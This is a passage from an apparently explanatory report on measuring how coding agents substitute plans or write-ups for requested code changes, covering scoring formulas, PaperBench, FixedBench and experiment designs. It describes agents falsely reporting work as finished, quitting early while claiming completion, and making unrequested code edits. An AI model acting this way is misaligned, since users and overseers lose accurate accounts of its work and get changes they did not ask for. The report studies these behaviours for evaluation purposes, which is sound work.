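The evaluator should then test the judge against human labels. Two people should first label the same runs independently. If they often disagree, the evaluator should revise the definitions before testing the judge. In a test by Oota and colleagues, two people who judged whether agents had followed their plans reached a kappa of only 0.35. Once people agree well enough, the evaluator compares the judge with them on the same runs, revises the judge's prompt, and only then applies the judge to the remaining runs. The final test should exclude any runs used to improve the prompt.

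The sample should include cases that are easy to get wrong, such as an honest plan, a false report of finished work, a small fix with a long summary, a restored edit, and a document the user wanted. Twenty runs, the number experts scored to check the overthinking measure, would allow only four of each.

If substitution is rare, a judge that does well on a balanced test set can still be wrong about most of the runs it flags in ordinary use. In a hypothetical example, 20 of 1,000 runs are substitution, and a judge finds 18 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 980. It raises 49 false alarms, so only 18 of its 67 flags (27%) are correct. If a comparison of the files first narrows the 1,000 runs to 60 candidates that include all 20 real cases, the same judge raises about two false alarms, and 90% of its flags are correct.

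## Scoring the behaviour and testing its causes

An evaluator who can recognise substitution in single runs can measure how often an agent does it, and can then change one condition at a time to find out why. The basic measure is the substitution rate:

`substitution rate = substituting runs / runs in which the user asked for the work and the agent could do it`

The substitution rate depends heavily on which runs are included in the denominator. Suppose an evaluator collects 120 runs. In 25 of them the user wanted only a plan or an explanation, and in 15 a real obstacle blocked the agent. Substitution was possible in the other 80. If it happened in 12 of those, the rate is 15%. Dividing by all 120 runs would give 10%, and adding more requests for explanations to the test set would lower that figure further even if the agent's behaviour stayed the same.

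The evaluator should decide which runs count before looking at what the agent did. Dropping tasks that the agent never solves could understate how often substitution happens, because it may be most common on those tasks.

Requests with several parts also need a scoring rule. If an agent substitutes documentation or a plan for one of three parts, the evaluator can count the whole run as a substitution or only a third of it. Either is defensible if the evaluator states the rule and applies it throughout.

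### Three agents with the same score

The substitution rate should stay separate from task success and from the honesty of the agent's reports. In this invented example, each agent completes 100 runs in which the user asked for the work and the agent could do it. The combined score is the plain average of three percentages: working changes, runs without substitution, and accurate reports.

| Agent | Working changes | Failed attempts | Substitutions | Accurate reports | Combined score |
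|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 35 | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| B | 60 | 5 | 35 | 100 | 75 |
| C | 40 | 55 | 5 | 90 | 75 |

Agent A attempts nearly everything but misreports 30 runs, so its user has to check every claim. Agent B is always truthful, and a user who replies "go ahead" might get many of the 35 missing changes. Agent C mostly needs to program better. The combined score doesn't show these differences, and A and B look the same on task success alone.

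### From flagged runs to an estimate

A rate of 12 in 80 comes from a sample, so the agent's long-run rate could be higher or lower than 15%. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range. If `p` is the observed rate, `n` the number of runs and `z` is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is:

`[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)`

With p = 0.15 and n = 80, the centre is 0.166 and the half-width is 0.078, so the range is about 9% to 24%. A simpler textbook formula gives nearly the same range here but fails for rare behaviour. If none of the 80 runs showed substitution, the simpler formula would give a range of 0% to 0%, while Wilson's would give 0% to 4.6%.

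Both formulas treat the runs as independent. If the 80 runs are 20 tasks with four attempts each, and the agent always does the same thing on a given task, the evaluator has only 20 independent observations, and the interval widens to about 5% to 36%. Resampling whole tasks instead of single runs accounts for the dependence between attempts at the same task.

The next step corrects for the detector's mistakes. Suppose it catches 90% of real substitutions (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of other runs (its specificity). The corrected estimate is:

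`(flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)`

This gives (0.15 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.85, or about 12%. The numerator subtracts the 5% of runs that the detector would flag even if substitution never happened. The denominator is the difference between the detector's 90% chance of flagging a substituting run and its 5% chance of flagging any other run. About 9 of the 80 runs would be substitution. The detector would catch 8 or 9 of them and wrongly flag 3 or 4 others, for a total of 12 flags.

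Applying the same correction to the ends of the Wilson interval gives roughly 4% to 23%. The true uncertainty is larger, since the detector's 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity are also estimates from a sample. Specificity matters most when the behaviour is rare. If it were 90% instead of 95%, the corrected rate would fall from 12% to about 6%, whereas lowering sensitivity from 90% to 80% would only raise it to 13%. An evaluator should therefore test the detector on many runs without substitution. The corrected rate can be negative, which usually means the detector makes fewer false alarms on these runs than in its own test.

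### Partial credit in PaperBench

Agents seldom complete very large tasks, so graders often give credit for parts of them. In PaperBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, agents have to reproduce the experiments of 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, describe how they and the papers' authors broke the work down into 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements of three types:

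- **Code development:** the source code appears to contain a correct implementation.
- **Execution:** the code ran when the evaluators launched the agent's script on a fresh machine.
- **Result match:** the output of that script agrees with the paper.

The requirements form a tree, and each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores of the items below it. A plan earns no credit under any of the three types of requirement, so an agent that submits only a plan should score zero.

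In preliminary experiments, some models described a plan for replicating the paper instead of calling tools to do it, though no count was given. The agents' final instructions were to reproduce the paper, "not just write a plan for how to do so".

Even then, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently finished early, claiming either that it was done or that it had met a problem it couldn't solve. Starace and colleagues therefore built a second agent, IterativeAgent, which could not end its own run. They prompted it for only the next step, and the harness sent an instruction to continue whenever the model sent a message without a tool call. The table shows average scores in percent.

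| Model | Could it stop early? | Overall | Code development | Execution | Result match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Yes | 13.2 | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| o1 | No | 24.4 | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 2.6 | 5.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| o3-mini | No | 8.5 | 16.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 21.0 | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 16.1 | 27.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

o1's overall score for replicating papers almost doubled, but the separate scores show that it wrote much more code without running any more of it successfully. Allowing o1 36 hours instead of 12 raised its overall score only to 26.0%. Claude did worse with the new agent, which the researchers attribute to prompts that suited OpenAI's models better. The new agent changed both the stopping rule and the prompts, so the experiment can't show which helped o1.

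These models are long out of date. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.2-Codex outscored its earlier models on ten of the papers. The closest results for current models come from *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with a similar design and 93 tasks from fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics. It reruns every submission from scratch. GPT-6 Astra had the best average score, 59.08%, but scored above 90%, the threshold for full reproduction, on only 13.98% of the tasks.

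Across the ten systems tested, the average scores were 62.73% for modelling, 61.83% for execution and 42.91% for validation, the category that covers evidence for the paper's claim. Current agents therefore seem much better at getting code to run than the PaperBench agents were, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. The grader could use the agent's report to find evidence, but not as a substitute for missing evidence.

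A partial score is most useful next to a strict one. *PAPERBENCHX* reports both, and so does *PRBench* (2026), a benchmark of physics papers in which a run succeeds only if it scores above 0.9 on every dimension. Neither score measures how often an agent substitutes documentation or plans for the requested work, because an agent can score 59% either through honest but incomplete work on every task or by finishing some tasks and writing plans for the others.

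### When a plan deserves credit

Giving points for a plan can make substitution score higher than attempting the task. Suppose a rubric for the retry task gives 30 points for a sound plan, 30 for correct code and 40 for a client that passes the outcome check. An agent that writes a good plan and stops gets 30 points, while an agent that skips the plan and gets half of the client code right gets 15. Without the points for planning, they would get 0 and 15.

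Scoring code without running it has a milder version of this problem. PaperBench has a cheaper variant, Code-Dev, that grades only the code-development requirements and skips execution. o1 scored 43.4% on it, and its Code-Dev scores correlated only weakly (0.48) with its full PaperBench scores. The LLM judge was also least reliable on code-development requirements. o3-mini's F1 score as the judge was 0.72 on these and 0.94 on requirements for matching results.

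Other papers, including *What Makes AI Research Replicable* (2025), have adopted the Code-Dev variant because it is cheap. That is reasonable for comparing how well agents write code, but a Code-Dev score should not count as evidence that an agent carried out an experiment.

A plan deserves credit when the user asked for one or a real obstacle blocked the agent. It can also earn a separate score when the evaluator wants to know where a long task went wrong. *ReplicatorBench* (2026), which covers replications in the social and behavioural sciences, grades each field of the agent's plan against a reference and then grades the execution separately. Separate scores make a missing experiment visible even when the plan is strong, whereas adding them together would let the plan make up for the missing experiment.

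### Controls against unwanted edits

An agent that edits a file in every run, whatever the user asked for, has a substitution rate of zero. To catch this, evaluators should include tasks that require no code change, such as a question about the code, a request for a plan, or a bug that has already been fixed. The unwanted-edit rate is the share of these runs in which the agent changes the code, and evaluators should report it alongside the substitution rate.

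FixedBench tests how agents respond to a report of a bug that is already fixed. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the correct fix to each, and gave agents the old bug report. The agents should have left the program alone, though they could still edit tests, comments and documentation. Across five models and four harnesses, agents made unwanted changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

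The researchers then varied the instructions for two of the models. The table shows how often each model correctly left the program alone.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it, or report that it is gone and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

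Telling the agent to reproduce the bug first did not help Sonnet and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Results improved when the instruction also said that the agent could report the bug as gone and stop. An LLM judge's reading of Sonnet's runs supports this. Sonnet recognised that the bug was already fixed about equally often under both instructions (79.5% and 81.0%), but it more often refrained from editing when it was explicitly allowed to do nothing.

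The last instruction, which permitted the agent to do nothing, did not reduce success on ordinary unfixed bugs. Sonnet solved 72.5% of them with the instruction and 72.0% with the bug report alone. But the instruction worsened results on partly fixed bugs. For 150 tasks, the researchers applied a wrong or incomplete patch from a weak model, so the program still needed work. Sonnet wrongly left the program alone in 70.7% of these tasks with the bug report alone and in 81.3% with permission to do nothing. For GPT-5.4 mini, the share rose from 77.3% to 93.6%.

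Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that agents have a bias towards action, but their figures suggest that the models also had trouble telling whether a fix had worked. Given only the bug report, both models left the program alone more often when the bug was still there than when it was gone. The comparison is rough because the partly fixed bugs were a harder selection.

The study also comes closest to measuring substitution with the partly fixed bugs. In these runs, the user had reported a fixable bug, and the agent finished without changing the program. If the agent ended by saying the bug was already gone, the run meets all three conditions for substitution. The study doesn't report what the agents wrote, so an unknown number of these runs may have ended differently. An evaluator should count such runs under a separate label, because an agent that misjudges a patch needs to test more carefully,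 and telling it to act instead of writing could bring back the unwanted edits.

### Experiments that separate the causes

FixedBench compares instructions by changing only the text around the tasks, which is a good model for experiments on substitution. The table lists five experiments of this kind.

| Suspected cause | Difference between the two versions | Expected result if the cause is real | What could mislead the evaluator |
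|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Fix the bug" or "suggest a fix for the bug" | Fewer edits after "suggest" | Prompts that also differ in length or detail |
| Mode | Plan mode off or on | Fewer edits with plan mode on, even if the editing tools remain | A mode that changes the tools and the system prompt together |
| Context | The harness reports ample or scarce space, while the real space stays the same | Earlier summaries and fewer edits when space seems scarce | An agent that takes a low figure as a request to be brief |
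| Obstacles | Nothing in the way, or a folder the agent cannot write to | More reports and fewer patches in the blocked version | Failed attempts that also use up steps and context |
| Training | Reward from tests or from a judge that reads the agent's text | More plans and reports from the text-graded model | A text-graded model that is also worse at programming |

The wording, mode and obstacle experiments each include a version in which a written answer is correct, so the evaluator should compare how often the agent finishes each version without making an edit. These comparisons show whether the agent responds to the condition, but they don't explain why it writes a plan when the user wanted a change.

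Both versions of the task have to ask for work that the agent can do. The wording experiment could compare "fix the bug" with "review the code and implement a fix". The mode experiment could compare an agent that has just left plan mode with one that was never in it, to test the suspicion in the Cursor reports that the switch from planning to building goes wrong. The obstacle experiment could use a command that fails once and works on the second try. The context experiment already meets the requirement, because the actual context space never changes.

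Running the same tasks in both versions allows a paired comparison. Gloaguen and colleagues used McNemar's test, which ignores tasks that end the same way in both versions. Suppose that, out of 80 tasks, there are 12 where the agent substitutes only when told to "review and implement" and 3 where it substitutes only when told to "fix". If the wording made no difference, these 15 tasks should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time.

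An evaluator can also vary all four conditions together, which gives 16 combinations. Running each combination 18 times takes 288 runs, with 144 for each condition at each of its two settings. If the runs are independent, that is about enough to detect a difference between rates of 5% and 15% four times out of five. The combined design can also hint at whether causes reinforce each other, for example whether a failed command leads to a written report mainly when the agent believes it is short of context. Confirming such an interaction would take many more runs.

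If an agent still substitutes writing for the task when the request is worded plainly, plan mode has never been on, it is well within its token limits and nothing fails, the most likely remaining causes are the system prompt and the model's training. The system prompt is easy to test by swapping it for another. Testing the training requires two copies of the same starting model, trained on the same tasks for the same number of steps. Tests grade one copy's work, and a judge grades the other's written output. If rewarding written output causes substitution, the copy graded by the judge should substitute more, especially on tasks it rarely solves.

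No published experiment appears to have varied any of these conditions and counted substitution. The nearest results measure other outcomes, and they suggest that one sentence can greatly change what an agent does. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), agents worked on projects whose AGENTS.md file contradicted the existing code. Adding one sentence raised the share of choices that followed the code by 87.2 percentage points, to 91.4%. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs without the sentence and in none with it. The researchers created these conflicts deliberately, so a sentence probably has a much smaller effect in an ordinary project.

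The amount of reasoning seems to matter less, at least for unwanted edits. On FixedBench, GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the program unchanged in 61.5% of tasks at low reasoning effort and 65.8% at the highest, which is not a significant difference. The same model scored 60.5% at the highest effort in the main experiment, so repeating the test may change the score more than adjusting the effort does.

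The training experiment is the hardest to run well. A copy trained on judgments of its text instead of test results will probably be a weaker programmer, and it may write plans because it fails more often. The evaluator should therefore compare the two copies on tasks that both solve about equally often when they attempt them. A third copy, which earns points for its text only when the tests pass, would show whether rewarding text is harmful in itself or only when text can replace the work. Outsiders could run this experiment on a small open model, but only a developer could repeat it on a model the size of GPT-6 Astra.
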